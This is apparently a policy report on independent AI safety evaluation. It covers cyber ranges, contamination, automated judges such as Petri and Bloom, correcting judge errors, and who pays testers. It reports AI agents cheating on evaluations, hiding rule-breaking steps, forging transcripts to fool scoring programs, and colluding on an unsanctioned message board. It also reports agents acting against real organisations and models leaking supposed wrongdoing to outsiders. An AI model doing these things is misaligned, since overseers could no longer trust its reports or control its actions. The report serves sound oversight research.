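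Evaluators can keep an old test suite useful by limiting the resources models can use. In its suite of short hacking tasks, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments that the model reads or writes) per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview still solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate the measure it uses to compare models. The limit makes results comparable over time but understates what the models can do, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overstating it.

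### Eight months of simulated company networks

The history of AISI's cyber ranges shows how quickly a good test suite can stop being useful. A cyber range is a simulated computer network, built by experts, that a model must get through in many steps. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* introduced two. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

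| 2026 | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before April | Both | No model had finished either |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview finishes in 3 of 10 attempts and averages 22 steps; the next best model averages 16 |
| May | Both | A newer version of Mythos Preview finishes The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 |
| July | The Last Ones | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 come close to completing every step |
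| December | Zero Energy, the hardest range | GPT-5.6 Sol fails every attempt; GPT-6 Astra succeeds in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 |

In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. AISI then built harder ones, including Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this range took five months to design, build and secure, and that it has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. When the results came out, Henry de Zoete, who heads AISI, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

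The results may overstate the models' success somewhat, since a setup error gave them extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do.

Suppose five people worked full-time for the five months to build Zero Energy, for a total of about 110 person-weeks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers three models, so building the range alone comes to 37 person-weeks per model, more than a whole deep test in the invented budget. AISI would have to use the range on 11 models to bring the total work per model down to 24 person-weeks.

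The range may well be reused, because a range that the best models always beat can still measure other things. AISI expects to test other developers' models. Models that succeed also still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Older ranges also remain useful for testing weaker models. In July, AISI used The Last Ones to estimate that open-weight models were about seven months behind the best closed ones on that test.

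### Between public and secret

Publishing a test suite lets anyone check it for errors, but it also lets developers train on it, which can contaminate the test. Keeping the suite secret reduces this risk, but outsiders then have to trust its author. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of how well benchmarks measure what they are meant to, recommends preparing for contamination in advance.

**Held-out tasks.** A test suite's author publishes some tasks and keeps the rest hidden. If the author publishes 30 of 100 tasks, chosen at random, a model that scores 90% on the public tasks and 60% on the hidden ones has almost certainly trained on the public tasks or very similar ones, because a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Hidden tasks may not stay hidden once evaluators use them, since a developer that hosts its own model can usually log the prompts. AVERI's pilot with Google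 DeepMind, in which Google could not see the prompts, shows that this exposure is avoidable when the developer cooperates.

**Marker strings.** The test suite's author puts a long random string, often called a canary, in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any file that contains it. Evaluators can also give a model the first part of the string. If the model completes the rest, that is strong evidence that it trained on the files. A model that doesn't complete it may still have trained on the tasks, because someone may have copied or paraphrased them without the string.

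**Controlled lending.** An evaluator can lend a suite under a contract that forbids passing it on, or host the suite and let borrowers connect a model to it without holding the files. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* describes a commercial version of the second arrangement, with dozens of ready-made ranges that the company hosts and manages. Lending allows more use of a suite without publishing it, but any borrower might leak it. If each of ten borrowers independently had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%.

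Evaluators can replace tasks on a schedule, as the recent version of ExploitBench does with newer flaws. Old scores are then hard to compare with new ones unless evaluators run some models on both sets of tasks. AISI did this with an existing range and a new one, testing seven models in 122 runs. During these tests, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters. Harder replacement tasks therefore need better containment, which adds to the cost of building them.

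Test suites would be cheaper to renew if software could build the tests. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that turns exercises with a single flaw into larger networks and checks that each can be solved. Evaluators can also delay renewal by including tasks that no current model can do. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenge in the hardest of four tiers, so evaluators can still use that tier to measure progress. The difficulty labels on the other tiers are less reliable, since both models did better on the "Hard" challenges than on the "Medium" ones.

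### Depending on someone else's tests

Evaluators who run the same test suite can catch each other's setup mistakes, as government institutes try to do in joint exercises, but they will all repeat any error in the tasks. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. If a shared task has a loophole that lets models cheat, every evaluator who uses it could get the same false score, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

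A test suite's author may also have its own interests. Irregular works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic as well as with governments, so an evaluator that takes no money from developers could still rely on tests from a company that needs developers' business. This matters less if borrowers can read the tasks and change the scoring, which is hardest with a hosted suite that keeps its files secret.

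Relying on the developer's own tests is worse, because the developer knows them in advance, may have tuned its model on them, and has chosen what they leave out. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own measures and criteria instead of only validating a company's. Developers are nonetheless writing some of the shared standards. Axios reported in summer 2026 that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a common benchmark for how much harm a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) can do. Those companies know a lot about jailbreaks, and a common measure would be useful, but outside evaluators would need some say in what counts as serious.

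Evaluators could keep some independence by adding a few tasks of their own to every shared suite. If that took 3 person-weeks per test, each deep test would take 19 person-weeks instead of 16, and evaluators could run 94 a year, covering 59% of pairs. They would lose about half of the gain from reuse, but they would test each model on some tasks that its developer had never seen and no other evaluator had used. A large difference between a model's scores on the shared and the new tasks would be an early sign that the shared suite was wearing out.

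## Automated and model-assisted evaluation

In the invented budget, running a deep test and reading the transcripts takes 10 person-weeks, and reuse doesn't shorten that. AI models can now do much of this work, along with parts of the building and reporting.

Automation has gone furthest in tests of how a model tends to behave. One AI model writes scenarios and plays the user, and a model judge (an AI model that scores another model's output) rates the transcripts. People still do some of the work at every stage.

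| Stage | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing scenarios | Turns a short description into detailed situations | Choose what to look for and check that the scenarios fit |
| Playing the user | Writes the user's messages and makes up the output of any software in the scenario | Correct behaviour that no real user would show |
| Running the tested model | Holds hundreds of conversations in parallel | Arrange access and computing power |
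| Scoring transcripts | Rates each transcript for the behaviour in question | Label a sample to measure the judge's errors and read the worst cases |
| Drafting findings | Summarises scores and patterns | Decide what the results mean |

### Petri

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that automates most of these stages, in October 2025. A researcher gives it "seed instructions", plain-language descriptions of situations to investigate. For each one, an "auditor" model plans and starts a conversation with the tested model. The auditor can write the tested model's standing instructions, invent tools for it and make up what they return. It can also roll the conversation back to try a different approach. A judge then scores each transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of the truth), so that people can read the worst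 ones first. Anthropic says testing one idea this way takes only minutes of hands-on effort.

The pilot ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. In some scenarios, the tested model worked as an agent inside a fictional organisation and came across evidence of wrongdoing. Several models tried to report it to outsiders, and some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The researchers found this by changing one feature of the scenario at a time, which would be slow if they built each version by hand.

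Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a larger version. Two auditor models each run 181 seed instructions once, giving 362 transcripts per tested model. Three judge models, each from a different company, score every transcript, for 1,086 sets of scores. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many of the scenarios could provoke the behaviour being scored, which is largely arbitrary.

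The new version is also designed to make the test harder for models to recognise. A classifier checks each of the auditor's turns and triggers a rewrite if something looks implausible, and the developers rewrote many of the seed instructions by hand. Together these changes cut the rate at which Claude models remarked on being tested by a median of 47%. However, they also made opportunities to misbehave appear later and among more routine material, and some models missed them. A low score can therefore mean either that a model chose not to misbehave or that it didn't notice the opportunity.

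Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Dish, an add-on to Petri's third version, runs tests with the standing instructions and scaffolding that a model has in real use.

### Bloom

Petri looks broadly for problems. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues built a companion tool, Bloom, to measure how often one chosen behaviour occurs. One agent studies the researcher's description of the behaviour, another writes scenarios meant to bring it out, and a third runs them while playing the user and any tools (*Bloom*, 2025). A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. A "meta-judge" then writes a report on the whole set. According to Meridian Labs'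 *Petri Bloom*, Bloom has since become a layer on top of Petri and supplies the scenarios that a Petri user would otherwise write.

The team built tests of four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage, in a few days and ran them on 16 models. To check that Bloom measures something real, they used hidden instructions to give models ten quirks, such as flattery or defending inanimate objects. Bloom separated the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. These results are encouraging, although a quirk that a model is instructed to display is probably easier to detect than a tendency that shows up once in a thousand conversations.

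### How well judges agree with people

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 model judges. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the transcripts in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Anthropic published the results for individual judges, including these:

| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
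|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

Forty transcripts is a small sample, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of the two top-ranked Claude models, which they acknowledge probably helped those models. All five judges are also more than a year old, so the figures are better evidence of how much judges vary than of how well current ones perform.

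A high correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate rate, either. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would still put them in the right order, but many more would reach the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues checked for this problem by sorting scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the low and high ends.

The choice of model matters at the other stages too. When GPT-5 played the user, the altered and ordinary models differed by only about 1 point on one of the planted quirks, compared with about 6 points when other models played the user. An evaluator who picked GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was absent. In a test of whether models favour themselves, changing how long the evaluating model reasoned changed much of the ranking, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask users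 to publish their configuration with every result.

### Correcting a judge's errors

Suppose a judge scores 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 (1%) contain a bad behaviour. If it catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, it flags 80 bad transcripts and 495 harmless ones, 575 in all. Only 14% of the flags are correct, and the observed rate of 5.75% is almost six times the true rate.

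At ten minutes per transcript, the judge still cuts the reading from about 42 person-weeks for all 10,000 transcripts to 2.4 for the 575 it flags. But 20 bad transcripts remain among the 9,425 unflagged ones, and a reviewer who read 500 of those at random would find about one on average.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct the observed rate with a formula from 1978 for imperfect screening tests. The observed rate is made up of the bad transcripts that the judge catches and the harmless ones that it wrongly flags:

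observed rate = (true rate × catch rate) + ((1 − true rate) × false-flag rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the example, that is (0.0575 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.0075 ÷ 0.75 = 1%.

Comparisons between models need the correction as well. If a second model behaved badly in 3% of its transcripts, the same judge would flag 7.25% of them all. The second model misbehaves three times as often as the first, but its raw score is only about a quarter higher. With this judge, raw scores are too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above. If evaluators used it to count successful hacking attempts, a model that succeeded 90% of the time would appear to succeed 72.5% of the time and so look less dangerous than it is.

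The formula requires the judge's error rates, which evaluators estimate from a calibration set of transcripts that people have also labelled. Small mistakes in these estimates change the result a lot when the behaviour is rare. If the judge's false-flag rate were really 4%, the same 575 flags would imply a true rate of 2.3%. If it were 6%, the formula would give a negative rate.

Labelling 200 harmless transcripts would show only that the true rate lies between zero and about 5%, using Lee and colleagues' method for calculating the margin of error. Labelling 1,800 would narrow the range to between zero and about 2.5%, and would take 7.5 person-weeks at ten minutes each. If people instead spent that time reading 1,800 randomly chosen transcripts without a judge, they would find about 18 bad ones and could put the rate between roughly 0.5% and 1.5%. This judge is therefore better at finding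 examples of such a rare behaviour than at measuring how common it is.

Evaluators can do better by having people check the transcripts the judge flags. If people read all 575 flagged transcripts and confirm 80, dividing by the catch rate gives 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 bad transcripts, or 1%, and the false flags no longer affect the estimate. Measuring the catch rate still requires known bad transcripts. Evaluators could plant some, as Gupta and colleagues planted quirks, but the judge may catch planted examples more easily than natural ones.

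According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), using one model's calibration set to correct the judge's scores for another is also risky, because the judge's accuracy can differ between models. Calibrating separately for each model avoids this, but the result can still be biased if the labelled transcripts differ from those in the real test. A careful comparison of 14 models might therefore need 14 sets of human labels.

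### AI as a safety researcher

AI agents do best at safety research when they have a score to aim at. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train bad behaviour out of small open-weight models. The study covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would search the literature, propose a training method and train the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks whose test questions the agents never saw. The agents posted their results to a shared leaderboard and built on each other's work.

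The best methods closed part of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a measure instead of doing what the user wants). For every failure, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not targeted, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents targeted a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

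Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the researchers' ideas closed 20%. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

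The agents also relied on benchmarks that people had already built and checked. An evaluator facing a new risk has to decide what to measure and whether the measure is any good, and the study didn't test that.

A monitoring model found that the agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. Some resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules. AI agents that run safety tests might take similar shortcuts to make a test look finished. Evaluators could copy a safeguard from Chen and colleagues, who required each agent to write up its method before training and didn't let it change the write-up after seeing the result.

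In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how well models judge work that has no score to optimize. Experienced researchers rated AI-written proposals for safety research, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Human researchers agreed with the final preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The margin of error was about 10 percentage points for each model, so even Fable 5 may be little better than chance.

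Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. The task is hard for people too, since the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions and the filtering.

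Evaluators make similar judgements when they decide which tests are worth running or whether an ambiguous transcript shows a serious problem. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI research agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive, because so much of the work is hard for people to check. TASTE gives their argument some support, though it tested models' judgement of proposals, not safety assessments the models produced.

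### What automation adds to the budget

If automation cuts the running and reading in each deep test from 10 person-weeks to 4, each test takes 18 person-weeks in total, and the 1,800 available are enough for 100 tests.

| What automation shortens | Person-weeks per test | Deep tests a year | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 75 | 47% |
| Running and reading, from 10 to 4 | 18 | 100 | 62.5% |
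| Also building, from 10 to 5 | 13 | 138 | 86% |

The last row is plausible for tests of tendencies, given how quickly Gupta and colleagues built theirs. It is much less plausible for a cyber range such as Zero Energy, which took AISI five months to build.

If every model-risk pair has a 6% chance of a hidden danger and tests still catch 80% of cases, the 100 tests would find 4.8 dangers a year instead of 3.6. The gain disappears if automation lowers the catch rate to 60%. Four person-weeks also leaves little time for calibration. Reading the 575 flagged transcripts in the earlier example would take 2.4 person-weeks. In the remaining 1.6, people could label fewer than 400 transcripts for calibration, far short of the 1,800 that still left a wide margin of error.

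### Paying for computing instead of people

At about $19,000 per person-week, saving six person-weeks is worth about $117,000 per test. Automation saves money only if the additional computing costs less than that.

For many tasks, AI agents will cost less than human researchers. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour in model fees for each agent, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. In an earlier study, Anthropic spent about $18,000 on 800 hours of research by AI agents, or $22 an hour, including the cost of training models.

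Long transcripts can cost far more to analyse. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face break-in, estimates that the three investigators used about $400,000 of model access. That is roughly $300 for each of the around 1,300 extremely long transcripts, although some of the money went on experiments and other data. Even if all three investigators had worked full-time for the four weeks between their first visit and publication, their labour would have cost about $233,000 at the budget's rate. If each of the 100 automated tests used as much computing as METR did, the total would be $40 million, more than the $35 million cost of the evaluators.

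OpenAI gave METR this access for free, with unusually high rate limits. Evaluators who share one rate-limited connection might not be able to run a large automated test even if they could pay for it. Relying on free credits also gives the tested company another way to limit the work.

### What automated evaluators miss

Judges mostly find what they are told to look for. Bloom measures one behaviour at a time, and Petri's judge scores a fixed list of qualities. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated shared tricks on an unsanctioned message board. A judge that scored each transcript separately for deception might have flagged many transcripts without revealing that the agents were working together.

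Even with a clear question, AI analysts make mistakes. METR describes the AI agents that did much of its analysis as "often-unreliable". The classifier it used to sort the agents' messages was especially bad at separating attempts to trick the scoring program from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR merged the two categories. The investigators also thought that "PHASEONE", a common word in the messages, referred to a stage of a project, until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The mistake shows how easily an analyst, human or AI, can misread a large body of machine-written text, and a model judge would not have had OpenAI's staff to ask.

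A model can also tamper with the transcript that the judge reads. The agents in the incident wrongly believed that a scoring program would check their transcripts to see how they got their answers. Some worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found forgeries of this kind, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A judge that sees only the transcript would score the forged version, so evaluators need a separate log that the tested model can't change.

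Gupta and colleagues warn against using Bloom to check whether code works or a difficult mathematical solution is correct, since the judge model may not be capable enough to tell. Automatic checks are better where they exist, as in capture-the-flag exercises. Bloom also simulates tools instead of running them, so it can't show what a model does when its actions have real consequences.

### Judges from the company under test

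The best judges are often models made by the companies that evaluators test. Bloom's published comparison of 16 models used Claude Opus 4.1 at every stage, and Claude models had the lowest rates of bad behaviour overall. They may behave better, or a Claude judge may be more lenient towards answers written in a style like its own. One of the four behaviours Bloom measured was models' tendency to favour themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 43% of those tests, less often than the GPT models (53% to 61%), but this is still a reason not to have a model graded by another from the same family.

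Using judges from three companies, as Petri 2.0 does, is a partial solution. Evaluators can leave out the tested developer's judge and see whether the ranking changes, although judges from different companies may still make the same mistakes. Anthropic has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that makes evaluation tools, to keep it independent of any AI company. However, users still have to choose a model to act as the judge.

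If evaluators send transcripts of an unreleased Google model to a judge that OpenAI hosts, OpenAI receives its competitor's outputs and the test material. Running an open-weight judge on their own computers would avoid this. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B was the weakest judge in the table, but newer open-weight models may do better. Evaluators could check this with a few dozen hand-labelled transcripts.

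### Work that still needs experts

Petri's developers say that when they write seed instructions, they spend most of their time thinking of behaviours to look for, including ones that only future models might show. They draw on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues, then read the resulting transcripts to see whether the auditor did what they intended.

People also have to supply the labels that calibrate a judge. A careful reader with clear instructions may be enough for a sycophancy test, but a test of chemical weapons knowledge needs someone who can tell whether a proposed synthesis would work, and few such people work for evaluators. Automating the reading could therefore leave evaluators with enough computing power to run a hundred tests but too few specialists to check the judges.

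AI-written reports need the same kind of checking. When Gupta and colleagues planted a quirk that made a model defend inanimate objects, Bloom's meta-judge correctly identified that the model was attributing moral worth to the objects, and rated the risk as "moderate". An expert would want to know what harm the rating referred to before passing it on to a company's board.

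## Paying testers from a common fund

Brundage and colleagues say that philanthropy and payments by frontier AI companies now fund expert evaluators' salaries. A common fund would collect money from many payers and choose the testers itself, so that no developer hires the people who judge its model.

### Why a paid tester has reason to please

Under "auditee pays", the tested company chooses and pays its tester. This arrangement is about to become more common, because the six companies that agreed to outside auditors under the White House accord will hire their own by December 31, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

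The main problem with developers paying their own testers is that testers want repeat business. At the invented budget's cost of $467,000 per deep test, an evaluator that did five tests a year for one developer would lose about $2.3 million a year if the developer went elsewhere. It could avoid this without lying, by stopping elicitation early, picking an easier test or describing a worrying result mildly. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that competition makes this worse, because a developer that shops around will find the most lenient tester. Credit-rating agencies faced the same pressure before the 2008 financial crisis. Testers also worry about their reputations and licences, but Weil expects the desire for business to outweigh those concerns.

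Developers can influence evaluators by controlling access to their models, even when the evaluators take no money from them. METR takes no money from AI companies and now also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it was once open to them. It still needs the companies' models, and Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them access to the next model.

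Free computing, such as the model access OpenAI gave METR for the Hugging Face inquiry, gives developers another source of influence over testers. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) adds that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, though a version of it had taken part in the incident, and couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

### Who else could pay

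Under a levy, every developer above a certain size pays an independent body an amount set by a formula, such as a share of its research spending. The body picks the evaluators and decides which models they test. A developer that dislikes a report still owes its share the next year. The body could also test models whose developers contribute nothing, such as open-weight models from abroad. If contributions are voluntary, though, the largest contributors can threaten to stop paying, giving the body the same reason to please them as an evaluator that developers pay directly.

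A regulator could instead run the pool and collect the money as a fee. It can make payment compulsory, and the law may also let it demand access. But politicians can cut its budget, and it needs staff who can tell good evaluators from bad ones. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) questions whether private assessors are needed. It suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are roughly five frontier laboratories to cover.

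Weil would prefer that insurers pay for testing. The law would require developers to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would examine the developer or hire an evaluator to do it. Insurers have reason to assess the risk accurately, because they pay claims if they underestimate it and lose customers if they overestimate it. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing body, is a precedent. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment.

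The argument is weaker for the worst risks. If a catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer anyway, careful testing saves it nothing. Weil accepts this, noting that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and wants public oversight of such risks and a duty on insurers to disclose their assessments. In the invented budget, insurers would probably pay readily for tests of hacking risks but much less readily for tests of biological weapons risks.

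With philanthropic funding, developers don't pay the testers. Philanthropy can also raise large sums, at least for a well-known evaluator. METR raised roughly $71 million in commitments in six months, enough to pay all 100 evaluators in the budget for two years. But donors have their own priorities and may lose interest.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the tester | Remaining pressure on the tester |
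|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee pays | The tested developer | The tested developer | To keep the client and the access |
| Levy | All large developers, by formula | An independent body | To keep the access |
| Regulator's pool | Developers, through fees | A public agency | To suit the government |
| Insurance | Developers, through premiums | The insurer | To concentrate on insurable losses |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Usually the evaluator picks its own subjects | To suit donors and keep the access |

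Brundage and colleagues also mention payments from business customers in high-stakes industries. They do not yet recommend any of these funding models, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

### The AI Safety Fund

The industry already has a small common fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners. It has made two rounds of grants. The second gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* of December 2025. One grant went to Apollo Research to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. The fund has also supported new tests, including SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which the Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes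 as a test of whether models could help with dangerous virology work.

These are research grants, and none of the second round's projects tests a particular release. The fund is also too small and slow to pay for such tests. Its original $10 million would cover 21 deep tests, less than a third of a year's work in the invented budget. The Forum asked for proposals in late 2024 and announced the grantees about a year later, and a developer may replace its models several times in that period.

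The fund has also become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran it until Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, an industry body, now manages the fund directly and awards grants to organisations that may test its members' models. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects, so the fund seems to be winding down rather than preparing to pay for regular testing.

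### A plan for a larger fund

In July 2025, the policy website Tech Policy Press published *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), which proposes a common fund. Each leading developer would pay in about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution that Koivula and Tlaie estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors, who would need good security and a track record in this kind of work.

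Koivula and Tlaie add that assessors should rotate away from a company after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference, and that companies should face sanctions if they retaliate. Having a non-profit in charge would also reduce the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool their money.

The plan relies on the Forum to recruit the founding members and provide the first money, so the companies could decline. It cites Meridian's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, although Meridian had announced its closure the month before. Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the charge, because a developer that rents its computing power may have little capital spending. A charge based on all research spending, including rented computing, would be harder to avoid.

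### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that auditors report differently when someone other than the audited firm pays them comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat. The state's High Court had introduced audits for highly polluting plants in 1996. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to measure its emissions three times a year.

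On paper, the system had strong safeguards. Audit teams had to recertify every two years, auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

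The researchers randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. The median visit took place ten days after the audit.
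4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, while back-checks found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants in the new one, so better auditors don't explain the change.

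About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the gap, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came mostly from the worst polluters, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

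The researchers introduced the first three parts together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

### Which parts would work for AI

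The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. A set fee stops developers from bargaining the price down until thorough work is impossible, and would also stop them from offering low pay to qualify for the EU Code's exemption for developers that can't find an evaluator. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation and licensing may achieve little while the audited company still picks and pays its auditor.

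Random assignment would be harder because few organisations can test whether a model could help with biological weapons, so a draw might have only two or three names in it. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all taking the same standard measurements, and they volunteered for more audits than were available. Drawing a new evaluator for every release would also lose the savings that continuous review gets from using evaluators who already know the developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better where auditors have a lot to learn about each client.

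Back-checks would use up testing capacity. If a second team reran 20% of the deep tests at 10 person-weeks each, the average test would take 26 person-weeks and the evaluators could do 69 a year instead of 75. Disagreements would also be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where both teams measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods. Two honest teams can get different results from the same AI model because one is better at elicitation, so an evaluator who found something the checkers missed could lose a bonus for matching the back-check. It would be safer to check that evaluators ran the tests they reported and left out no bad results.

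The biggest difference between the Gujarat plants and AI developers is what happens after a report. In the year before the study, the regulator's orders had cut off power or water at least once at about 10% of the plants. Few AI developers face anything similar, so more honest reports might change their behaviour much less, especially since the Belfer Center's researchers found few documented responses.

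### What a small levy would buy

Suppose that five developers each spend $10 billion a year on research (an invented figure) and pay 0.1% of it into a fund:

5 × $10 billion × 0.1% = $50 million a year

$50 million ÷ $350,000 = 142 evaluators

The $350,000 estimate, also from IFP, includes a salary of $195,200. If the fund paid METR's top salary of $503,000 and other costs stayed the same, each evaluator would cost about $658,000.

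| Levy rate | Money raised | Evaluators at $350,000 | Evaluators at $658,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $25 million | 71 | 38 |
| 0.07% | $35 million | 100 | 53 |
| 0.1% | $50 million | 142 | 76 |
| 0.2% | $100 million | 285 | 152 |

Deeply testing all 160 model-risk pairs in the hypothetical budget would take 214 evaluators, 114 more than it has. At $350,000 each, the extra staff would cost $40 million a year, or 0.08% of the five developers' research spending. Koivula and Tlaie's rate would raise $50 million to $250 million from five companies, enough for 142 to 714 evaluators in a field that employs only a few hundred people.

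The real cost per evaluator is probably higher. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, so it may spend up to £660,000 on each of them, including computing and support. Model access could also add a lot, and much of that money would go back to the developers being tested. But even if each of the 75 deep tests used as much model access as the Hugging Face inquiry, staff and model access together would cost $65 million, or 0.13% of the research spending.

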